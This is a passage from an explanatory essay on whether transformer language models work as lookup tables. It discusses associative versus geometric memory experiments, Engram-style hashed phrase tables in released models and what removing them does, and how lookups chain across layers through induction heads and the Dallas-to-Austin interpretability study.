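The tests on Othello and colours used small or early models. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Their algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method without random choices took longer by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the network's size. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that removing this factor had been a huge open problem for decades. He quotes the researchers' statement that the model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", after which they checked and simplified the work.

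No text contained this algorithm, so the model can't have retrieved it exactly. It may have retrieved parts of it, since other researchers had already published a linear-time algorithm that does use random choices, as well as decades of attempts that came close.

Another AI result shows more clearly how old and new material can combine. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. When OpenAI announced a proof that five are not enough either, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected to find a cleverer search for a larger network. Instead, the proof showed that any valid five-colouring would yield a more regular one, related to the "measurable"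 colourings mathematicians had already studied, and that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch notes that measurable colourings were an old idea, but using them to reach a conclusion about all colourings was new.

A defender of approximate retrieval could say that the model retrieved a familiar strategy, in which mathematicians answer a question for well-behaved objects and then extend the answer to the rest. But past proofs that use this strategy may share almost no wording with the new one. Most of the work is recognizing that the strategy applies to this problem and finding the steps that make it succeed. The model might have done that work through a very long series of approximate retrievals, each building on the last, or by a quite different procedure. The finished proof, like Maha's arrival at the school, is compatible with both.

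## Two ways of storing facts: separate entries and shared geometry

In the usual theory of how transformers store facts, every person, place or thing has a vector unrelated to all the others, and a separate matrix records the facts about them. This gives a model no way to identify similar cases, so it can't use them to answer a question. Recent experiments show that transformers can also store facts by arranging the vectors themselves so that related things lie close together.

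### A matrix with one entry per fact

Suppose that roads link six villages in a row, A to B, B to C and so on up to F, and a model has to learn which villages are neighbours. In the usual theory, the model stores these facts in an associative memory. Each village u gets a random vector Φ(u) of length 1. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the dot product of two different villages' vectors is close to 0. The memory itself is a matrix:

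W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ

The sum has one term for every pair (u, v) that occurred together in training, here in both orders. To check whether A and B are neighbours, the model computes the score Φ(A)ᵀWΦ(B), which equals:

Σ (Φ(A)·Φ(u)) (Φ(v)·Φ(B))

A term is close to 1 if u is A and v is B, and close to 0 otherwise. So the score is about 1 for neighbours and about 0 for every other pair. A and C, which are two roads apart, score no higher than A and F, which are five apart.

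This memory has all four marks of a table. It has one entry for each pair, training stores the entries in advance, and the model reads them in a single step. The entries are also independent, since adding or removing a pair changes only that pair's score. The rotation of arrows lacked this independence because most arrows are mixtures of its keys, but here the keys are the only inputs.

In practice, the vectors are not exactly at right angles, so the entries interfere slightly, as *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) notes. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) notes that theorists have typically relied on idealised assumptions, such as exact right angles or unlimited training data. But interference between random vectors is only noise, and it carries no information about how the villages are connected.

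### Vectors arranged like a map

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with "geometric memory". In its simplest form, geometric memory has no separate matrix, and the score for two things is the dot product of their vectors, Φ(u)·Φ(v). Training arranges the vectors so that the scores reflect distances across the whole network of facts.

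We could place the six villages evenly around half a circle, 36 degrees apart. Neighbours then have a score of 0.81, villages two roads apart 0.31, and the two ends of the row −1. The model can still find a village's neighbours because they have the highest scores, apart from the village's score with itself, which networks learn to suppress. But in this memory C is also closer to A than F is, although no training example paired A with C or F.

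The lay summary of *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* compares the two kinds of memory to a two-column list of adjacent countries and an atlas. Either can be used to look up which countries border France, but the atlas also shows roughly how to get from Portugal to Poland.

### The path-star experiment

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested which kind of memory a transformer uses by having it memorise path-star graphs, which have a central node and many separate arms of equal length. Each node was an arbitrary symbol. The graphs had 5,000 arms with a path length of 5, or 10,000 arms with a path length of 6 or 10.

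The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on two kinds of examples. In the first, the model had to produce a node adjacent to a given one, and these examples covered every connection in the graph, in both directions. In the second, it had to produce the whole path from the centre to a given node at the outer end of an arm. The path examples covered 75% of the arms, and the researchers tested the model on the rest. It had seen every connection on those arms, but never a path along them.

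Only the first step out from the centre is difficult, because the model must choose among thousands of arms. With 10,000 arms, a guess would be right 0.01% of the time. After that step, each node has just one onward neighbour, so the model can continue by recalling single connections. On graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes, the model chose the correct first step for up to 100% of the unseen arms, even when the path examples trained it on that step alone.

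This should have been nearly impossible to learn with an associative memory. To choose the right arm, the model would have to start at the outer end, look up the next node inwards, and repeat from there until it reached the node next to the centre, all in one forward pass. The training signal would depend only on whether the final answer was right. With ten candidate operations at each of six stages, there would be a million possible chains, and a chain with five correct stages would do no better than one with none. Gradient descent would therefore have no small improvements to follow towards the correct chain.

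Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the usual aids to learning these chains. All the paths in a graph had the same length, so the model couldn't begin with short ones. The arms met only at the centre, so it couldn't reuse parts of paths it had already learned. They admit that the argument is still an intuition, because existing proofs that chains are hard to learn concern other tasks.

Two comparisons support the intuition. In earlier work, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed path-star graphs to defeat models that learn by predicting the next token. When the graph is in the prompt instead of the model's parameters, transformers do no better than guessing, even with 20 arms or fewer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also repeated their experiment with the embeddings frozen at their random starting values, so the vectors couldn't move closer together. That model still failed after 50,000 passes through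 the training data.

In the successful models, the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm had become more alike than vectors from different arms, even for arms whose paths the model had never seen. To choose the first step, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches that of the last node it was given, which takes a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

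In one respect, geometric memory is more like a table than a chain of lookups is, because it reaches the answer in one step. The model connects the two ends of an arm during training, much as McDermott's compiler did work while preparing the table that would otherwise have been done during the conversation. But no training example linked the two ends of the unseen arms, so the model had to infer the connection.

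Graphs in which every node branched were harder. Accuracy on new paths was still above chance, but the task was much more difficult if the test paths shared no branches with the training paths. On the large path-star graphs, the model failed if it had learned the connections in only one direction. There is little independent evidence so far. Poveda (2026), in *Geometric Memory Reproduction*, reported about 60% accuracy on a graph with 10 arms and zero on smaller graphs, and ran out of computing credit before finishing a run with 1,000 arms.

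### Why does a map form?

An associative memory would fit the training examples about connections just as well, so it isn't obvious why a transformer would arrange its vectors like a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations and rejected them. The same grouping of vectors appeared in models trained only on single connections, so practice at finding paths isn't necessary. On small graphs, networks with frozen embeddings memorised every connection as separate entries, so lack of room for those entries isn't the reason either.

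Separate entries are also easier to learn. In a wide network, an associative memory formed in two steps of training, while a geometric one took about 100. A geometric memory saves little or no space on path-star graphs, because its size grows with the number of nodes, an associative memory's grows with the number of connections, and these graphs have almost equal numbers of both.

Their partial explanation comes from the simplest network that forms such a map, which has only an embedding table and scores pairs by their dot products. They compared the network's embedding vectors with the graph's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern that assigns a number to every node, and any arrangement of the nodes is a mixture of these patterns. In the smoothest patterns, neighbours have similar numbers. For our row of villages, one smooth pattern rises steadily from A to F, while the most jagged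 one switches between positive and negative at every village. Smooth patterns describe a graph's broad layout, and jagged ones add local detail.

During training, the jagged patterns faded from the network's vectors and a few smooth ones remained. Researchers call this preference for smooth patterns spectral bias. It appeared even when each vector had 100 numbers, far more than the number of nodes in the graph, so the network had room for the jagged patterns too. Spectral bias explains how a network that learns only about neighbours can end up with information about distant pairs.

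The simple network's behavior doesn't explain why a transformer tends to form a map instead of separate entries, because the simple network has no separate matrix and so can't store facts in the usual associative way. Transformers can store facts either way, and their maps are less tidy. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the maps are less tidy because transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

How a network stores facts also depends on how it is trained. One small network stored a ring of 15 nodes as separate entries when its embeddings started out large and it learned slowly. Learning faster, or steadily shrinking the parameters towards zero during training, made its memory more geometric.

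### Facts stored in a subject's own vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied facts that are more like encyclopedia entries. They invented 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, standing for things like birthplace and occupation, and chose every answer at random. They then trained a one-layer transformer to memorise all the answers.

After training, each subject's vector was roughly a sum of parts, one for each of its answers. The feed-forward layer used the relation in the question to pick out the right part. To confirm this, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts with new random ones and calculated subject vectors to encode them, but left the feed-forward layer unchanged. With no further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. It could not have done this if the feed-forward layer had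 stored the old facts as keys and values.

This undermines the assumption that a feed-forward layer involved in recalling a fact must store it. But the model is just as much like a table, because the facts are stored in the embedding table instead, where each subject's row contains all its answers. Rewriting one subject's row should not change facts about other subjects.

Facts about the same subject are less separate. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to hold everything, 78% to 84% of the model's errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. This is like reading the wrong column in the right row of a table. At similar overall accuracy, these mistakes made up 39% of errors in models with frozen embeddings and 84% in models that could adjust their embeddings.

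Some evidence suggests a similar arrangement in full-sized language models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict facts about a subject from the model's internal vector at the end of the subject's name. In three models, the map's first choice was right for 53% to 55% of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. A linear map can therefore often recover the answer from these vectors, but this doesn't prove that the models retrieve it that way.

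It is even less certain that language models build maps like those in the path-star experiment. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used small and mid-sized models and arbitrary symbols, and they note that language presents things and their relations far less neatly. Language models have had mixed results when asked to combine two facts without writing out the steps.

### When one new fact changes other answers

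Suppose that a new road joins villages A and F, turning the row into a ring. An associative memory adds an entry for this pair and leaves the others alone. A geometric memory has to move its vectors. One arrangement that fits the new facts spreads the villages around a full circle, 60 degrees apart:

| Pair | Associative, before | Associative, after | Geometric, before | Geometric, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
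| A and F | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| B and E | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | −1.00 |
| B and F | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.50 |

Much of this change is harmless, because each village's highest scores are still with its neighbours. But the new fact also changed an answer about B, which it didn't mention. F used to be the village farthest from B, and now it is closer to B than E is. This is correct, since F is two roads from B, through A, while E is three roads away.

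To add the new road to Block's table, by contrast, the programmers would have to find every conversation in which someone asks for directions and rewrite the replies one at a time.

Dependence between facts can also do damage. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* reports that editing one fact in a small transformer distorted the arrangement of the other entities, and sometimes destroyed it. Editing facts about the days of the week caused similar damage in Llama and Mamba models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect retrieval from a geometric memory to be approximate, and warn that it may produce associations that don't exist. A model that stores B and D close together might wrongly answer that a road joins them.

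A memory is therefore not intelligent just because the items it stores depend on one another. The patterns in Hopfield's network do too, but when it stores too many, they corrupt each other. In the ring of villages, learning one fact changes others according to how they are related, so it also helps in inferring them.

Many facts have few such relations. For example, learning one country's capital tells us almost nothing about another's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that associative memory adequately describes how transformers handle unconnected facts. A single model may well store some facts as separate entries and others as positions in a shared geometry, but nobody yet knows how to measure the proportions.

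## Language models with literal lookup tables inside them

In an ordinary transformer, any tables that training produces are mixed in with everything else, so researchers can only infer them. Some recent language models also contain a lookup table that their developers built in. Researchers can remove this table and see what the rest of the model does without it.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and DeepSeek, describe one such design, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that some text takes reasoning to predict, but much of it consists of names and set phrases that hardly vary, which is why simple n-gram rules can predict so much. A transformer's embedding table covers only single tokens, so for longer phrases the model has to "simulate retrieval through computation".

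Their example comes from earlier work that translated a model's internal vectors into words. At the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector in the first two layers stood for a country in the United Kingdom. By the fifth layer it stood for the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and it didn't stand for Diana until the sixth. Cheng and colleagues consider this a lot of computation to rebuild a fixed table entry every time the name comes up.

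Earlier designs, such as product-key memories (Lample and colleagues, 2019) and those in *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges and colleagues, 2024), also added large stores of keys and values to transformers. Those models find rows by searching learned keys (Han, Jung and colleagues, *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, 2026), while Engram computes the row number directly from the text.

### From a phrase to a row number

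Suppose a model has just read "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This cuts a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, to roughly 100,000. Engram then looks up the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales".

A table with a row for every possible phrase would need about 10 billion rows for pairs and a quadrillion for triples. Engram uses much smaller tables and a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any phrase into a row number:

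z = φ(g)

e = E[z]

Here g is the phrase, φ the hash function, z the row number, E the table and e the row that the model fetches.

In a simplified example, the table has 11 rows. The hash function multiplies the first token's number by 3 and the second's by 5, adds the results, and uses the remainder after division by 11 as the row number. Tokens 12 and 7 give 71, which leaves a remainder of 5. Tokens 4 and 3 give 27, which also leaves 5, so the two phrases share a row.

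To limit the confusion, Engram has eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own hash function. If the second table's function multiplies by 4 and 1 instead, the first phrase gets row 0 and the second gets row 8. The model joins all the rows it fetches, 16 in this case, into one long vector, so two phrases that share a row in one table still almost always get different vectors.

This is close to how Blockhead works. The model matches exact strings of tokens, apart from the merged ones, and fetches rows filled in during training, in a single step. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in the computer's main memory instead of on the AI chip, which slowed the model by less than 3%.

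However, Engram's table lacks two of the four marks. It doesn't have one entry per input, and its entries aren't independent, because changing a row affects every phrase that shares it. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that hashing therefore changes the meaning of a memory entry. Independence may not be desirable here, since *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that adding more separate hash tables improved predictions only modestly, while enlarging a set of components shared by all phrases improved them more consistently.

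### A gate that depends on context

The fetched vector e is the same wherever the phrase occurs, even if the phrase is ambiguous or another phrase has affected its rows. Engram therefore adjusts how much of the vector to use. One learned matrix turns e into a key k, and another turns it into a value v. The query is h, the residual stream at the current position, which already reflects earlier text. The gate is:

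α = σ(norm(h)·norm(k)/√d)

The function norm rescales a vector to a standard length, d is how many numbers the vector contains, and σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 2 gives a gate α of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The model multiplies v by α and adds the result to the residual stream. (The original design also mixes in values from nearby positions.) Unlike the total weight in an attention head, this gate can be close to zero, so a table entry that doesn't fit can add almost nothing.

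*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram tables. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at the book title's "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly named Anthony Burgess, but with the tables compressed to about one bit per number, it named Ellen Gilchrist.

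The same entry can also matter much more in one sentence than in another. Chen and colleagues measured the strength of the gates by summing their squares. For the phrase "a good", this sum was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

### Adding a table without adding parameters

Larger models usually perform better, so a fair test has to add the table without making the model bigger. Cheng and colleagues did this with mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token, so most of its parameters are idle. Developers can move some of these parameters from experts to table rows without changing the model's size or the computation per token.

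Cheng and colleagues varied the share of spare parameters in the table, using models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss was lowest with about 20% to 25% of the spare parameters in the table. In the larger model, it fell from 1.725 with no table to 1.711. With about 60% in the table, the models did no better than with no table.

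They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, and the other had 55 experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The table raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9. It raised the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, from 57.4 to 60.4, though the paper's abstract gives this gain as 3.4 points. On PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and works, the score rose only from 19.2 to 19.4.

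The table of phrases helps more with reasoning than with facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that it does work that would otherwise occupy the early layers, which leaves more layers for everything else. When they converted the early layers' vectors into predictions, the predictions were closer to the final answer in the model with a table. Its vectors at layer 5 were most like the other model's at about layer 12. The table also seems to free attention for distant text. On a test that required finding several hidden sentences in a long text, the table raised accuracy from 84% to 97%, even when the two models had started with equal loss.

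*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports less success with a similar design. Loss was again lowest with 25% of the parameters in the table, but benchmark scores showed no clear improvement over a model of equal size without one. The BBH score was 65.5 with the table and 65.7 without it. The team trained about four times as long as Cheng and colleagues, relative to the number of parameters used for each token, so the advantage may shrink with longer training. When they added a table without removing any experts, BBH rose from 53.4 to 57.6. Making the table still larger kept lowering the loss, but many benchmark scores levelled off.

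### Switching the table off

To find out what the trained model used its table for, Cheng and colleagues switched the table off and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text supplied.

They warn that this test runs the model in a condition it was not trained for, because the table was always available to its other layers during training. The disruption could lower scores on complex tasks for reasons unrelated to what the table stores, so they concentrated on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, where the results were clearest.

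The caveat also applies to the result on facts. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the model with a table kept only 29% of its score when the table was turned off. But a model trained without a table scored 48.8, close to the 50.7 of the model with one. Evidently a transformer without a table can store most of these facts in its other layers. The ablation therefore shows where this model stored its facts, but doesn't show that a model needs a table to store them.

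### Tables in released models

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on September 10, 2026. According to its technical report (DeepSeek, 2026), the model has 552 billion parameters plus 196 billion in Engram tables, which feed into the second and fifteenth of its 40 layers. The tables cover phrases of two, three and four tokens. Each of the two layers has eight tables for each phrase length, and each table has about 16 million rows. For each token, the model fetches one row from each of the 48 tables, out of about 768 million rows in total.

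Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in tables, all of which feed into its second layer.

Han and colleagues tested both models, and a third called LongCat-Flash-Lite, with every lookup returning zero:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with and without tables | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with and without tables | LongCat-Flash-Lite, with and without tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 44.2, 20.9 | 36.3, 26.6 | 26.6, 11.8 |
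| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.2, 82.2 | 86.8, 85.9 | 80.8, 28.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4, 95.8 | 87.6, 83.0 | 90.8, 13.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.6, 90.2 | 95.7, 94.5 | 68.9, 9.1 |

Without its tables, the DeepSeek model lost more than half its score on little-known facts but almost nothing in mathematics. Chen and colleagues, who used different prompts, found even larger losses on PopQA, 36.8 points for DeepSeek and 12.9 for Qwen. They note that DeepSeek's answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

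LongCat-Flash-Lite lost almost all of its abilities, and its MMLU score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. A table of short phrases can't have contained the solutions to new mathematics problems. The other layers had probably come to depend on the table's vectors to process any text, and losing them would cause the kind of disruption that Cheng and colleagues warned about.

DeepSeek's tables matter most for rare phrases. Chen and colleagues counted how often the model would read each row in a sample of 115 million tokens. They then used the gate and the size of the row to estimate how much each lookup contributed when the model answered PopQA questions. Among lookups of two-token phrases in the second layer, rows read more than 1,000 times in the sample accounted for 32% of lookups but under 4% of the total contribution. Rows never read in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups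 and 23% of the contribution.

Not every model uses such a table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), by an independent developer, describes two smaller models that learned to keep the gate closed. Deleting the 1.8-billion-parameter table from the larger of the two changed its loss by less than 0.001. However, a programming error kept the planned training method from running, so the result may not apply to other models.

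### Had transformers been simulating a table?

If Cheng and colleagues are right that ordinary transformers simulate retrieval, the early layers of those models resemble a table in one respect, because they turn the same short phrase into much the same result each time. A real table can take over some of that work. Vollmer's result is consistent with this view, since a table would be redundant if the early layers already did the same work, but the closed gates could have other causes.

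But replacing a computation with a table doesn't show that the computation was a lookup. A pupil who finds 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens isn't looking anything up, even though a multiplication table would give the same answer faster. The early layers may likewise compute what a table could store, without looking it up. In the example of Diana, the model goes from a country to a title to a person, with each step building on the last, whereas a table would go straight to the entry.

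It is also unclear how much of Engram's benefit comes from doing work that the early layers would otherwise do. Cheng and colleagues found that a single table worked best at the second layer and less well in later layers. But in the Qwen experiments, a table at layer 25 lowered the loss as much as one at layer 2, from 1.585 to 1.541, and improved the benchmark average nearly as much. A table at layer 25 can't save the early layers any work, because they have already run by then. It might instead help by supplying facts that the other layers had no room to store.

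The evidence better supports the view that lookup is one component among several. Engram's tables receive at most the last four tokens. In the sentence about the chicken that didn't cross the road, they return the same rows for "because it" whether "it" means the chicken or the road, so the model needs attention to determine which is meant. How well the model uses the tables also depends on its other components. Cheng and colleagues found that a table at the second layer, where one round of attention had supplied some context, worked better than one at the first. Removing the gate's dependence on context was among the changes that hurt performance most.

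Predictions improved as more of the spare parameters went into Engram's table, but got worse once the table's share passed about a quarter. Someone who thinks a language model is essentially one large table might have expected them to keep improving. That person could fairly reply that Engram's table is indexed by a few tokens, while Blockhead's is indexed by whole conversations. But nobody could build a table of whole conversations, so a model that takes account of the whole conversation has to do so in some other way.

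## What happens when lookups are chained across layers

The embedding table, the attention heads and the feed-forward layers all perform lookups of some kind, but this does not imply that the whole transformer is a lookup table. That would be true even if every part fetched exactly one entry instead of a blend, because the result of one lookup can determine the query for the next.

### What a 200-row table can do

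Take a table for adding digits. Each row lists two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, followed by the digit to write down and the carry for the next column. With ten choices for each digit and two for the carry, the table has 200 rows. A clerk who can't add could use it to find 478 + 356:

| Column | Digits and carry to look up | Digit to write | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8, 6 and 0 | 4 | 1 |
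| Tens | 7, 5 and 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 3 and 1 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 834. The table doesn't contain this sum, and the same 200 rows will add numbers of any length. A table with an entry for every sum would need a million rows for numbers of up to three digits, and 10⁴⁰ rows for numbers of up to twenty digits.

Each row is an ordinary table entry, but the whole procedure, like the pupil's long multiplication, has none of the four characteristics of a table.

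In 1936, Turing described an imaginary machine that extends this idea to every kind of calculation. It reads one square of a tape at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine only looks up each instruction and follows it, yet with the right table and enough tape and time, it can compute anything a modern computer can. If every machine made of lookups counted as a lookup table, every computer would be one, and the label would not distinguish transformers from other programs.

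Blockhead also chains lookups, and each reply becomes part of the next key. But every conversation has its own branch on the tape, so an entry for one conversation can't be used in any other. The clerk can reuse the same rows in endlessly many sums because a carry of 1 means the same thing wherever it came from.

In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) argue that a transformer is a computer whose program consists of stored associations. They describe an "associative Turing machine", which finds items in memory by their content instead of their address. The machine forms a query from its current state, and its memory returns a weighted mixture of the best matches. A function then combines this mixture with the current state to produce a new state, which the machine uses to form its next query. A key works like a condition ("if x is 5") and its value like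 an instruction ("then y is 10"). In a transformer, attention reads from memory and the feed-forward layer updates the state. The associations are learned by gradient descent instead of being written by a programmer.

Poggio and Buchet conclude that such machines can solve any problem an ordinary computer can, "given enough time and memory". This is a good reason to think that stored associations can do more than repeat what someone put into them. But the result only means that some choice of parameters could do this, and training may not find it. The condition about time also matters, because a single forward pass has very little of it.

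### A fixed number of steps

A better reply from someone who regards the transformer as a table is therefore that a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. A Turing machine can run for as many steps as a problem needs, but a forward pass goes through each layer once, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, has 40 layers. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't work through them in one pass, and training it on more text won't add layers. On this view, a transformer is more like a table that takes a few dozen steps to read than like a computer.

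The limit applies to steps that must follow one another, not to the total amount of work, since a layer can do thousands of things at once. A 40-layer model that added one column of digits per layer could add only 40 columns, but it is faster to combine columns in parallel. Each column either produces a carry by itself, passes on any carry it receives, or stops it. A pair of neighbouring columns does one of the same three things, so a machine can combine columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and work out the carries for 1,000 columns in about ten rounds. Computer scientists suspect that many other problems have no such shortcut.

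The reply is correct about the limit, but making it means abandoning the original argument. If the number of steps matters, then to tell whether a transformer is a table, we have to find out whether its later lookups use the results of earlier ones, and how long such chains can be. We can't tell by inspecting its parts separately.

### From word pairs to induction heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied what each additional layer contributes. They trained very small transformers and left out the feed-forward layers to keep the mathematics manageable.

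A model with no layers converts the current token's embedding directly into scores for the next token. It has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another. It amounts to a table of word pairs, in which "Barack" makes "Obama" likely.

One attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are rules about three tokens, the first of which can be anywhere earlier in the text. For example, if "keep" has occurred and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out a head's matrices to get two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table shows how strongly the current token attends to each possible earlier token. The other shows how attending to each earlier token changes the score of each possible next token.

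With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues call the model a "compressed Chinese room", after the philosopher John Searle's imaginary room in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They say they understand the model as one might understand a large database. They fully understand the algorithm, but nobody could keep all the entries in mind.

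Even in this model, the table's entries aren't fully independent. A separate entry for every three-token rule would require 125 trillion entries per head. Each head instead uses two tables of pairs, which take far less space but tie the rules together. A head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, and Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. The softmax also ties the rules together. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a better match elsewhere in the text can weaken the effect of "keep".

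In a two-layer transformer, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first have added to the residual stream. In the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, most heads made no important use of this and supplied more skip-trigrams, but a few were induction heads, which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with such heads "much more like a computer program running an algorithm" than a set of tables.

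Suppose that a news story mentions a racehorse named Teapot Thursday, and that each word is one token. When the word "Teapot" occurs again, an induction head predicts "Thursday" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a head at the position of "Thursday" attends to the position just before it and copies information about "Teapot". The vector for "Thursday" now also records that the previous token was "Teapot".
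2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Teapot" looks for a position whose previous token was "Teapot". It finds "Thursday".
3. The head copies "Thursday" from that position, which raises its score as the next token.

The steps work even if "Teapot Thursday" never appeared in the training text, because none of them depends on an association between the two words. The first uses only their positions, the second checks whether two tokens are the same, and the third copies whatever token the head has found. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, repeated three times in a row. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though statistics about which words go together couldn't help.

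Wang and Sato show that we can build the whole mechanism from associative memories. The first layer needs one entry per position, linking it to the position before. The matching and copying steps each need one entry per token, and each matching entry links a token to the record that it preceded another token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 100,000 entries, plus those for positions, can therefore handle any of the 2.5 billion possible token pairs. Every component is a lookup, but a single table would need an entry for each pair.

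Wang and Sato analyzed a two-layer model theoretically and found that the limits of induction heads depend on how the model encodes word order. If each position has its own vector, the link to the previous position grows weaker later in the text, so the model can overlook patterns there. If the model instead encodes the distance between tokens, the link is equally strong everywhere, but it doesn't work for tokens that were absent from training. Such a model can continue a new pair of tokens only if both are familiar.

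### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Large language models can also chain facts they learned in training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas.

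To find out, the researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder that had 30 million features, and traced how they affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-city features led the model to output "Austin".

Because the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly, Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, hardly changed the capital-city features, and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

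In the most telling test, the researchers changed the intermediate step. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the question still mentioned Dallas. If the model had relied on a single entry for the whole question, there would have been no Texas step to replace.

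Chaining lookups saves a lot of storage. With 1,000 cities and ten facts about each of 50 states, a model needs 1,000 entries that link cities to states and 500 for the facts about states. Storing the state facts separately for each city would take 10,000 entries. Chaining also lets a change to one entry affect many answers. If Texas moved its capital, one new fact would correct the answers for Dallas, Houston and every other Texan city.

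However, Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The method also takes as given where each attention head attends and doesn't explain why. The Dallas result therefore shows that a language model can chain two facts internally, but not that it usually does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, privileged set of internal representations that models can report and use flexibly in reasoning. This suggests that intermediate results like "Texas" may be part of a more general mechanism.

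### When the chain breaks

Models can appear to compose steps when they are reusing longer pieces of memorised work. Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represented multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem as graphs of elementary steps. The models did well on problems whose parts resembled calculations in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed as problems required more steps. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of each problem to memorised sub-steps instead of applying a general method.

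This is still a chain of lookups, but with larger entries than the clerk's 200 rows, and it fails when a problem needs an entry that isn't there. Errors also build up, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. The models in these experiments are now old, and later ones solve far harder problems, usually by writing out their reasoning. Researchers have to prevent a model from writing out its reasoning to see how well it chains lookups in a single pass.

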